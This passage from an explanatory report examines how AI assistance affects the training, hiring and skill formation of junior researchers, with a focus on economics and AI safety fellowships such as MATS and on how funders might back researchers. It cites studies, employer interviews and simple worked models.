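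The bargain fails in the third row even if the assistant gets more done than ever. The training may be worth far more to the assistant than the three hours the economist spends on it are worth to the economist, but the assistant has no way to compensate the economist for that time. In the last two rows, the bargain works again because AI makes more advanced work possible or takes over some of the teaching.

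Garicano and Rayo's main result depends on how much a senior has left to teach, which they measure by dividing the output of a fully trained person by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above Euler's number *e*, about 2.72, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

A simplified version of the bargain gives the same threshold. The junior hands over everything they produce but can leave at any time and earn what their knowledge is worth. To keep them, the senior has to teach fast enough for the junior's output to grow at the interest rate *r*. If training lasts *T* years and ends at an expert's output *X*, the junior has to start at *Xe*^(−*rT*), and the present value of their work to the senior is *TXe*^(−*rT*). Longer training gives the senior more years of work, but from someone who starts out less productive. The best length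 for the senior is 1/*r* years, so the junior starts at *X*/*e*. AI interferes with training only if it can already produce more than *X*/*e*, because juniors then have to start at a higher level and the senior has less to teach.

With an interest rate of 20% a year and an expert's output held constant, the results are:

| Expert's output divided by that of a novice who just beats AI | Length of training | Senior's gain, compared with before AI |
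|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 5 years | 100% |
| 2 | 3.5 years | 94% |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 73% |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 41% |
| 1 | None | 0% |

The senior's gain falls slowly at first and then collapses. But if AI also doubles what an expert can produce, that gain doubles, and training stays as profitable as before until the ratio falls to about 1.26. Rayo describes these two effects as a race. In computational research, the ratio is probably close to 1 for coding and much higher for choosing problems, so the bargain may depend on how soon juniors can start learning to choose problems.

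Research has some protection because funders often subsidize students' training through stipends, and subsidies are one of the remedies Kellogg Insight discusses. But stipends don't pay for supervisors' time.

### Are juniors losing their jobs?

Economists usually thank their research assistants in their papers, so Fourie used these acknowledgements to look for a change. The data cover 56,585 working papers from 24 series between January 2015 and October 2026. The main analysis compares papers by the same economist since 2023, so that differences between economists in funding or in how readily they thank people don't distort the result.

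Papers that did not report AI use named 0.83 research assistants on average, and papers that did named 0.55 more. All of this difference came from papers that used AI for research tasks such as coding or data work. Those that used it only for writing named no more assistants than papers that reported no AI use. Papers that reported AI use were also about five pages longer, mostly because of longer appendices. Fourie argues that economists run wider studies when AI makes the work easier to carry out, and that these studies create more work for assistants.

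Ambitious projects could also be more likely to use both AI and assistants, without one causing the other. A few very large teams account for part of the result, since leaving out papers with more than eight assistants shrinks the difference by about two fifths.

The number of names on papers can rise without any increase in jobs. An assistant who works on one paper one year and three the next gets three times as many credits in the same job. Total hours can even fall as the number of names rises. Suppose AI cuts an assistant's time per analysis from 10 hours to 4, while the study grows from 10 analyses to 20. The total falls from 100 hours to 80, even if a part-time student shares the work and the acknowledgments list two people instead of one.

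The share of papers from universities, central banks and similar institutions that thank at least one research assistant has stayed between 27% and 32% since 2022. Even so, assistants may be learning less on the job than they used to. Fourie points out that someone who builds a dataset from raw files learns to spot anomalies, while someone who reviews an AI's code may learn to check it without having developed that skill.

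The evidence from other occupations is contested. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other jobs, while employment of experienced workers was stable. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites studies that found a much weaker effect after accounting for remote work, or no distinct decline in junior hiring since chatbots appeared.

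### When good work stops proving ability

Juniors also work in the hope of a good reference, and AI may make references less informative. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models this for pre-doctoral fellowships in economics, where graduates assist a professor before applying for a PhD. The pay is often well below what they could earn in finance or technology, but a strong letter can get them into a leading programme. Admissions committees need these letters because they are bad at predicting who will do good research. Wang cites a finding that the median economics PhD graduate from Harvard had published the equivalent of 0.04 papers in the field's leading journal six years after graduating.

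In the model, professors hire fewer assistants if AI mainly replaces the assistants' work. If AI mainly makes able assistants more productive, small teams of very good ones become more valuable. Assistants with the same job title could also learn very different things, because professors who want as many papers as possible hire them to manage automated work, while those who want a few excellent papers train them to come up with ideas.

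AI also changes what others can infer about an assistant from their work. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 PhD places, and 20 of them have strong records. If all the places go to these 20, each has a 50% chance. If AI raises the number of applicants with equally strong records to 60, the chance falls to 17%. Everyone works harder to stand out for the same 10 places.

A research assistant can now also hand in a polished analysis without having thought much about it, which Wang calls "effort laundering". In Wang's model, professors who care about their reputation then base their recommendation letters on creative work they have watched an assistant do. Wang suggests short oral exams and replication checks to help admissions committees tell which applicants understand their work. The model has not been compared with admissions data, but a similar problem has already appeared in preprints, where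 AI has weakened the link between good writing and good research.

### What people learn when AI does the task

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI stops people from learning. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

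The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was largest for questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group wasn't clearly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant:

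| How people used AI | Number of people | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix and check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% |
| Did not have AI | 26 | 67% |

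The twelve people in the three high-scoring groups averaged about 69%, so they learned about as much as people without AI. But each group is tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much people remembered later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because people have to think even less about what to ask.

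More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group did worse at every level of experience. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that a professional learning an unfamiliar library is still a beginner in that area. An experienced researcher who moves into a new field with an agent's help could face the same problem.

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, ran a longer experiment with 133 patent lawyers. After 90 days, drafts by lawyers with an AI drafting tool scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than drafts by lawyers without it. Junior lawyers improved more than senior ones, as in most trials of AI assistants. All the lawyers then reviewed a draft without help from AI. Seniors who had been using the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better than other seniors, but juniors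 showed no average gain. AI therefore narrowed the gap between junior and senior lawyers' drafts but may have widened the gap in their judgement. If the same thing happens in research, it could help explain why senior economists pulled further ahead of juniors in Jiang and Wang's study.

However, the result for juniors is very uncertain. Only 24 juniors took the final test, and seven of them were in the group without AI, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. A comparison that small has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors. Juniors in the AI group were also more likely to score either well or poorly than juniors without AI. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

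In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) found signs of a similar split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI use would leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users who fitted the pattern more closely improved slightly more slowly. This wasn't clearly true of people who had qualified for international contests that ban AI. Those contests may select people who use AI to practise more effectively. But good programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt, so the pattern is an uncertain sign of AI use.

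Beginners may find it hard to notice that they aren't learning. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who program and found that students and inexperienced programmers used AI most. The number of lines of AI-written code people accepted at once was the best predictor of how productive they felt.

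### Could AI build taste sooner?

Routine work may never have been a very good way to learn. In interviews for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), senior software engineers credited their skill to years of menial tasks. But these are the people who succeeded, and they had no other kind of training to compare it with. A student who spends three months cleaning data learns a lot about that dataset but very little about how to choose research problems.

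AI could let students practise choosing projects much more often. At two projects a year, with a two-year wait for results, a student needs ten years to see 16 outcomes. With eight smaller projects a year and results after six months, it takes two and a half years. This works only if six months is long enough to judge a project, and it often takes much longer to find out whether a result was important.

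Students also have to learn from each project. If an agent makes most of the decisions and a student learns only a quarter as much each time, the student would learn about as much from ten years of faster projects as from 19 of the old kind, which is barely more than the 16 they would have finished at the old pace. Students could learn more by choosing each experiment themselves and writing down what they expect before the agent runs it.

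There is good evidence that computers can help people build skills they keep when working without them. Yao cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the gains among weaker players, so it narrowed the gap in skill itself. In the customer-support study, agents who had used the AI assistant still worked faster during its outages than they had before using it. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports a University of Minnesota trial in which students who used AI early in a project also did better later in it without AI. They may have gained a better understanding of that case rather than a general skill.

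The tool's design also affects learning. In another study that Yao cites, access to ordinary ChatGPT raised high-school students' grades on math practice problems by 48% but lowered their grades on an exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. None of these studies measured research taste, so the idea that AI will help people develop it sooner is plausible but untested.

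### More output now, fewer experts later

AI could raise juniors' output today and still leave a field with fewer people who can judge results in five years. In an invented example, 100 people enter a field each year, and 40 of them learn to judge results well within five years. AI then doubles each newcomer's output, but seniors take on only 80 newcomers a year. Of those who use AI to help them learn, 60% become good judges, compared with 10% of those who delegate everything to it. The number of good judges from each year's intake then depends on how juniors use AI, and ranges from 48 if they all use it to learn to 8 if they all delegate.

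| | Newcomers | Their output in the first year | Good judges after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| AI, and 70% delegate everything | 80 | 160 | 20 |
| AI, and 20% delegate everything | 80 | 160 | 40 |

A funder who looks only at output can't tell the last two rows apart. Each senior researcher who takes on fewer students may be making a sensible choice, because the harm falls on the whole field years later. Jeannot expects output to rise first, then the supply of trained scientists to shrink, and finally the ability to correct AI's mistakes to decline. Experts can lose skills as well. Yao cites a study of doctors who began using AI to look for growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, they found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before they began using it and 22.4% of the time afterward.

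The loss of training matters less if AI can soon judge research as well as experts can. If the AI Futures Project is right, that will probably happen before a student who starts today finishes training. But if it is wrong, a field that has stopped training people can't replace them quickly. In AI safety, where mentors are already scarce, there would also be fewer people to teach the next group.

Supervisors can find out much sooner whether a junior is learning. The mathematics students' exam revealed a problem that their practice grades had hidden, and Yao suggests similar AI-free tests wherever people practise with AI. In research, a supervisor could occasionally ask a junior to find the mistake in an agent's analysis without help. Shen and Tamkin's AI users had fallen furthest behind in debugging, which juniors will also need to supervise agents.

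## What do AI safety employers say they need?

AI safety organisations have far more applicants than they can take on, because too few senior people are available to supervise them. Employers also expect AI to change which researchers are most valuable, but they disagree about who will gain.

Much of the information about what employers need comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for about three months. MATS interviews employers to find out what kind of researchers to train.

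### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a forum username) interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety for MATS and described three types of researcher. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one, usually within an existing agenda. Connectors turn theoretical arguments about AI risk into new research agendas. Amplifiers know enough to contribute to research, but are best at managing people and projects.

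| Type of organisation in 2024 | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Few employers wanted Connectors. Most small organisations existed to pursue one founder's idea and had little use for someone with a different one. Funders preferred proposals that built on a few promising directions over speculative new agendas. Even so, many inexperienced people who wanted to be Connectors applied to MATS and similar programmes.

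The large companies wanted Iterators because they had a long backlog of experiments. Agents can now run many such experiments, which weakens one of the main reasons for hiring Iterators.

### What employers said in late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others. Even organisations with money to hire were limited, because each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors well. They therefore looked for people who could work independently almost immediately. They relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because a bad hire would waste scarce supervision.

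Employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments. Organisations also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Teichman later added that AI companies were looking for someone between an Iterator and a Connector, or at least for an Iterator with extremely good research taste.

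Interviewees also said that senior engineers benefited far more from coding agents than junior ones did. Seniors noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told it what to fix, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. If, for example, a junior finishes ten features a month with an agent instead of four, but a senior has to rewrite five of them, the junior's usable output has risen only from four to five, and the senior has lost time.

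This claim is about software that a company has to maintain for years. Code for a single experiment has to be correct, but it matters less whether anyone can build on it later. The difference between seniors and juniors could therefore be smaller in research than in engineering.

### What "raising the bar" could mean

MATS suggests that automation may raise the bar for human contribution. A higher bar could mean that the floor of output has risen, that the gap between strong and typical researchers has widened, or that employers now turn down people they would once have hired.

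In a simple example, a senior researcher working alone produces 8 units of work a month, and supervising a junior takes a quarter of the senior's time. Ignoring pay, hiring the junior is worthwhile only if the junior produces more than the 2 units a month that the senior gives up.

| | Senior's output alone | Output lost to supervising | Junior's output | Net gain from hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
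| No AI | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| AI doubles both people's output | 16 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| AI triples the senior's and doubles the junior's | 24 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| AI doubles the senior's and triples the junior's | 16 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

In every row with AI, the junior produces more than before, but must also produce more to be worth hiring. Getting hired becomes harder for juniors only in the third row, where AI has a widening effect. In the last row, where it has a levelling effect, even someone who produced 1.5 units before AI would now produce 4.5 and be worth hiring.

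The interviewees' description of engineers fits the third row. However, MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions, and nobody measured how much seniors and juniors produced with and without agents. Many of the interviewees were also senior themselves. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions found that most of the benefit of expertise came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a competent junior may be closer to a senior than employers think.

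The interviews are also a year old. If agents get better at detecting their own bad designs, juniors will need less of the judgement that employers said they lacked.

### Ryan Kidd's different forecast

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, advised on Teichman's report but made a different prediction around January 2026. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said coding agents would lower the minimum technical skill people need to contribute. Some companies had already changed their coding interviews to let candidates use AI.

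This would raise the floor for people who have good ideas but code badly, like the lopsided researcher in the example based on Shockley's model. Kidd also thought young people could have an advantage because many had used the latest tools constantly.

Kidd expected Amplifiers, rather than Connectors, to be most in demand within a year or two. As agents take over more technical work, managing people and AI systems becomes more of a bottleneck. Kidd warned that Iterators who don't learn to manage will be left behind.

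Both forecasts could be right. A field might need only twenty new Connectors, each extremely valuable, and two hundred Amplifiers to run the teams that pursue the Connectors' ideas. But Kidd may notice a shortage of Amplifiers more than other employers do, because MATS employs mainly Amplifiers and was trying to hire more.

A lower technical barrier also doesn't guarantee a job. Kidd said that employers had money and wanted to hire, but that candidates often weren't good enough to justify the extra management. Employers wanted people who could soon lead a team. A newcomer may therefore need less coding skill than before, but more skill at almost everything else.

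### Many applicants and few supervisors

The hiring bar can also rise because more people apply. Kidd estimated that the AI safety field was growing by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS were growing by 40–70%. If jobs grow by 25% a year and applicants by 50%, the number of applicants per job rises by 20% each year. After three years it is 73% higher, and employers can be much more selective even if AI has not changed anyone's productivity.

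Fellowships are already very selective. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126, or 5.7%, received offers. In summer 2022, MATS accepted about a third of applicants. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, receives nearly 20,000 fellowship applications a year for just over 100 places, according to its *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026).

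In 2026, 189 MATS applicants were good enough for at least one mentor to rank them, but 63 of them went on a waiting list instead of getting an offer. These 63 seem to have missed out for lack of places, although mentors ranked them lower than those who got in.

Roughly 2,000–2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. If 1,800 of them take research jobs, they will need 600 supervisors if each can manage three people, but only 100 if each can manage eighteen. Kidd mentioned one manager at Anthropic with eighteen direct reports. That probably works only if most of them need little help, which is why employers look for independence.

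The hardest roles for organisations to fill in spring 2026 included research manager, head of operations and grantmaker. Many fellowships train researchers, but few train people for these jobs. These shortages fit Kidd's prediction better than the one about Connectors.

### Checking employers' impressions against mentors' ratings

The ratings that MATS mentors give their fellows are the closest thing to a measure of performance. MATS (2026) compared these ratings with the information it had about each fellow at the application stage.

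Across three cohorts, people with higher scores on a coding test were more likely to get into MATS, but once there they were no more likely to impress their mentors. In 2024, by contrast, yams and colleagues had written that if two people got the same score on such a test, the faster one was the stronger Iterator. MATS tried to detect people who used AI on the test, so it mostly measured coding without AI, a skill that agents make less important. The cohort results don't show that people who can't code would do just as well, because MATS had already rejected most of the weakest coders.

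All the information in the applications together explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. Bad hires are therefore hard for employers to avoid, even with far more information than a CV provides. References from AI safety organisations, which employers trust most, were only modestly related to mentors' ratings and mostly repeated information from other parts of the application.

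Employers told Teichman that they wanted mentors to write standardised evaluations that rate qualities such as research taste, execution speed and independence separately. MATS mentors already rate fellows on four dimensions, but in MATS's data, fellows who score well on one tend to score well on all of them. Mentors seem to form one overall impression, so employers may not be able to tell from a longer evaluation whether a candidate has good taste or is just quick and pleasant to work with.

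The ratings also can't show whether AI has raised the floor. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, but mentors probably expect more from fellows as the tools improve. Someone who earned a 7 in the latest cohort may have done much more than someone who earned a 7 in the first.

The employers' forecasts have an even weaker record, because nobody has systematically checked them. When a reader of Teichman's report asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally assessed it, but thought such predictions were "directionally correct". But the people interviewed in 2024 had disagreed about what the field would need, so there was no single forecast to check.

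### What organisations did in late 2026

Some organisations may be acting on these forecasts. In August 2026, MATS launched a residency for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. Residents spend six months to two years on their own ambitious projects, and one of the three tracks is for people founding a new agenda or organisation. This is the clearest sign of growing interest in Connectors, whom few employers wanted in 2024.

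Anthropic took applications until 22 November 2026 for a residency aimed at professors, company founders and senior engineers, who don't need a background in machine learning. It pays the equivalent of $350,000–500,000 a year. Anthropic's reason for the residency is that, as AI improves, researchers increasingly need to be able to "frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing", which closely matches the employers' forecast. But the residents will start on problems that Anthropic's own researchers have outlined.

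Other new programmes are for people who build organisations. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. GovAI now offers a year's salary and about $150,000 in seed funding to people who want to start an organisation or project in AI governance and safety. It argues that there is more important work than there are organisations to do it.

However, organisations continue to recruit juniors. MATS has moved from two cohorts a year to three. If each cohort is as large as summer 2026's, MATS will train about 360 fellows a year, twelve times the maximum number of new residents. Its winter 2027 programme still accepts technical researchers with no experience of machine learning, and OpenAI started a safety fellowship for outside researchers in September 2026.

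Training places don't prove that employers want the people who finish, but over 35% of the people in past cohorts of the Anthropic Fellows Program have joined Anthropic full-time. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic still looks mainly for the ability to carry out research. Mentors propose the projects and fellows help shape them, but much of the work is what MATS would expect of an Iterator. The predicted fall in demand for juniors has therefore not shown up in these programmes, although it was not expected until at least late 2027.

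Each junior also has far more computing power. In early 2026 MATS budgeted $12,000 of compute per fellow for the whole programme, and Kidd said most people spent much less. For winter 2027, MATS offers technical fellows up to $16,000 of compute a month, two and a half times their stipend. A badly chosen project can therefore waste more money on compute than on the fellow's pay, so even a junior's research taste now matters more.

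Some employers are also trying to give AI better judgement. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* role pays philosophers, economists, lawyers and other experts $100,000–167,000 for four months' work. Their tasks include building tests and training environments for questions that have no single checkable answer. If this works, employers may need fewer of the people they now pay highly for their judgement.

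## Should AI safety back a few strong researchers or many?

An AI safety funder can concentrate its money on a few researchers with excellent judgement or spread it across many competent ones. It can instead pay for managers, organisers and policy staff. The best choice depends on how well the funder can pick people and how long AI-assisted research will still require human judgement.

### The case for backing a few

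Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) sorts this research into four categories by how soon AI will be able to do it. AI takes over a task sooner if people can specify it clearly and check the result easily. It also helps if feedback comes quickly, there is plenty of similar work to train on, and the task draws on only one or two fields.

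| Category | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical work | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6–12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test for flattery | On recent trends, AI can handle experimental projects of about a week by mid-2027 |
| C. Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | AI helps about twofold as a brainstorming partner, with no bigger change within 18 months |
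| D. Strategic judgement | Deciding which directions the field should pursue | Probably the last to go |

(Deceptive alignment is when an AI behaves well only to hide that it has other goals.)

Africa thinks the main shortage is in formalisation. Three of the five research agendas on Africa's own team still lacked a precise enough question, and more people to run experiments would not have helped the team find one. Africa therefore recommends that the field stop funding people mainly to implement others' ideas, and instead back researchers with good taste and build tools that let agents do the implementation.

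Making research easier to carry out also strengthens the case for backing people with good judgement. If agents let everyone run ten times as many projects, the absolute gap in valuable projects between people with good and poor judgement also grows tenfold.

Much of the forecast has held up so far. Agents can now do most of the execution in computational research, and in August 2026 the best model was still worse than researchers at choosing between safety proposals. The forecast for theory looks less accurate. Africa expected mathematics and theoretical computer science to need people for longer than machine-learning experiments, but by November AI was supplying the main ideas for proofs of long-open problems. Those problems had precise statements and checkable answers, so the results still fit Africa's account of which tasks are easy to automate.

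Africa holds some of the recommendations with low confidence, including the advice to hire many people with good taste. Better tools for checking claims about alignment could make formalisation much easier to automate, and taste might be mostly reasoning and search. Africa's notes from conversations also contain some evidence that taste is not the only shortage. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research named a lack of taste as the main bottleneck in alignment, but also described a key shortage of smart people who can carry out projects.

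### How well can funders pick strong researchers?

Backing a few strong researchers works only if the funder can identify them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that even the best candidate assessments correlate only moderately with job performance. Some programmes receive thousands of applications per cohort, so reviewers have very little time for each one.

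A simple calculation illustrates how much this matters. It is not an estimate for AI safety. Suppose the logarithm of researchers' output follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The funder ranks applicants by a signal, such as an interview score, that has a correlation of ρ with log output, and picks the top tenth. Their average output, divided by the average for all applicants, is:

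Φ(ρσ − 1.28) / 0.1

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, and 1.28 is the cut-off for the top tenth.

| Spread of output (σ) | Accuracy of the signal (ρ) | Average output of those picked (all applicants = 1) | Share of the true top tenth that the funder picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 32% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 32% |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 22% |

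If AI widens the differences between researchers and the signal used to select them stays equally accurate, the benefit of selection rises from 2.2 to 3.0. But if the signal's accuracy also falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the benefit ends up slightly below 2.2. The benefit depends only on the product of the signal's accuracy (ρ) and the spread between researchers (σ), so losing a third of the accuracy cancels out a 50% increase in the spread.

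These values are plausible for research. The top tenth produce 39% of all output when σ is 1 and 59% when σ is 1.5. The Polish figure for papers, 45.5%, lies between the two. For ρ, the information in MATS applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6. The true correlations could be higher, because MATS had already rejected most applicants, which hides some of an application's predictive power. They could also be lower, because a mentor's rating is only a rough guide to later achievement.

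AI may well widen the differences between researchers while making the best ones harder to identify. Polished writing is no longer much evidence of good research, and a candidate's published code may be mostly an agent's work. So even if the best researchers matter more than ever, a funder could still gain nothing from being more selective.

### The case for backing many

Even with the better signal in the table, the funder misses about two thirds of the strongest applicants. The easiest way to miss fewer is to reuse reviewers' work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes tell applicants when they were good enough but were rejected for lack of room, and that other programmes let those applicants go straight to the interview stage. Even similar programmes may look for different things, so someone who doesn't suit one may suit another.

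A higher floor strengthens the case for backing many researchers, because more people can now do useful work. The benefit is largest where mistakes are easy to spot. If a senior researcher has to check everything, each extra person takes up senior researchers' time, which is the kind the field is shortest of.

Funding many people can also protect the field against shared mistakes. Suppose ten research agendas each have a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Now suppose all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 20% chance of success if the assumption is true. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 45%.

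But adding people doesn't necessarily make the field's bets more varied. Braun (2026) complains in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and funding in AI safety reward unambitious research. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, was probably bad for the field overall because of what the people working on it could have done instead. He also thought the field's ambitious mood had made this research worse. Many researchers would dispute his judgement, but if he is right, hundreds of people made much the same poor bet.

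A funder that wants variety therefore has to look across programmes, since each one sees only its own projects. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* took a first step in December 2026 by labelling the projects of four fellowships by research theme. Such labels can show which topics are crowded, but not whether two projects on different topics rest on the same doubtful assumption.

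### The case for managers, organisers and policy staff

Some advocates of generalist careers think extra researchers outside the top tenth or so now add less than the people who manage, organise and fund research. Suppose an organisation has eight researchers and money for more, but nobody to handle recruitment and contracts. A ninth researcher adds one person's work, while a head of operations who enables it to hire four more researchers adds four people's. A second head of operations might add nothing, so the argument is for filling particular gaps.

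There seem to be several such gaps. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by the former grantmaker Julian Hazell that only 30–60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and pass up promising opportunities for lack of time. Openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. For senior posts, employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the field's mission, but they mostly find candidates who are only one of the two.

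The evidence for these shortages is mostly anecdotal. The review found no solid data showing that the field has too few founders, and it relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot about their own hiring.

*The current bottleneck is political will* (2026) argues that companies and governments aren't using the safety measures researchers have already found. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, scores the best company at 35%. A company that copied every best practice from the others would score 59%. By that measure, much of the possible improvement requires no new research, although even perfect copying would leave a large gap. The post also estimates that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers per advocate.

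Its author runs CeSIA, a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and discloses this interest. The post cites a tentative estimate by Greenblatt that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%, though Greenblatt now expects a smaller reduction. Even the original estimate doesn't show what one more advocate would achieve. The post also cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from different people. The study could also mean that each extra advocate has very little effect.

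Experienced people could fill many of these roles, but they struggle to get in. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 13 people who averaged 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and operations. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two new routes into the field that came out of the Generator Residency, a programme for generalists. They are a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. A single cohort of organisers created both, which is the kind of multiplication that advocates of generalists predict. It is too early to know how many people will find jobs through these routes.

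### Does AI add to human research or multiply it?

The value of training researchers now depends on how their work will combine with AI's later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) compares two models. In the additive model, alignment requires a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct AI and judge its results, so those who understand the problem better get more out of it.

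In a made-up example, AI can supply 100 units of research labour, and training raises a person's understanding from 1 to 1.5.

| | Additive model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 1 + 100 = 101 | 1 × 100 = 100 |
| With training | 1.5 + 100 = 101.5 | 1.5 × 100 = 150 |
| Gain from training | 0.5% | 50% |

If the additive model is right, most safety research done today will hardly matter once AI does far more of it. The field should then concentrate on getting safe and useful work out of future AI, or on campaigning for a pause that gives researchers more time. If the multiplicative model is right, the field should build up human expertise now and favour ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI won't make obsolete.

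Both models have problems. Iyer's apple-picking example counts against the additive one, because running the same agent twice doesn't produce twice as much progress. In Jones's model, people can limit progress even more than in the multiplicative one, because no amount of AI labour fully makes up for poor work on the tasks that people still do. But human ability has this value only while such tasks remain. Once AI can direct research as well as people can, the additive model fits better.

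The multiplicative model gives some support both to backing a few strong researchers and to backing many. If human understanding multiplies AI's work, a funder gets the most from each unit of AI labour by giving it to whoever understands the problem best, at least until that person runs out of time to check the results. But nobody knows who will understand it best after a few years of training, so there is reason to train more people than will lead projects.

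A sceptical commenter on the post described two options for people who want AI to solve a particular safety problem. They could study the problem themselves, so that they can supervise AI as a professor supervises graduate students, or they could work on scalable oversight, which means methods for checking and controlling AI more capable than its supervisors. The commenter preferred scalable oversight and didn't expect supervision skill to be the bottleneck for long. The commenter thought a more serious limit would be that people can't safely use the most powerful AI at all, and that better oversight would help with everyone's problems, while expertise in one problem helps mostly with that one.

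The post's author objected that nobody can yet measure whether an oversight method makes a more powerful model as safe as a weaker one, and that learning to measure this would take fundamental research. The commenter suggested a looser standard, that a company's safety team should be equally worried about both models. That standard is only as reliable as the team's judgement, so good oversight may still depend on people who understand the problem.

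### How long must human taste stay scarce for training to pay off?

Suppose someone can either start directing AI research now or train for a year first. If they train, they produce nothing that year but get 50% more out of AI afterwards. The table shows their total output before AI's research taste overtakes theirs.

| Years until AI's taste overtakes theirs | AI stays equally productive: without training / with training | AI's productivity doubles each year: without training / with training |
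|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 2 / 1.5 | 3 / 3 |
| 3 | 3 / 3 | 7 / 9 |
| 5 | 5 / 6 | 31 / 45 |

If AI stays equally productive, training breaks even after three years. If AI's productivity doubles every year, training breaks even after two, because most of the useful work comes near the end, when the trained person has more AI to direct. Rapid progress therefore makes training more valuable if people still direct the research, but it may also mean they stop directing it sooner. Including the mentor's time, which the example leaves out, would delay the break-even point.

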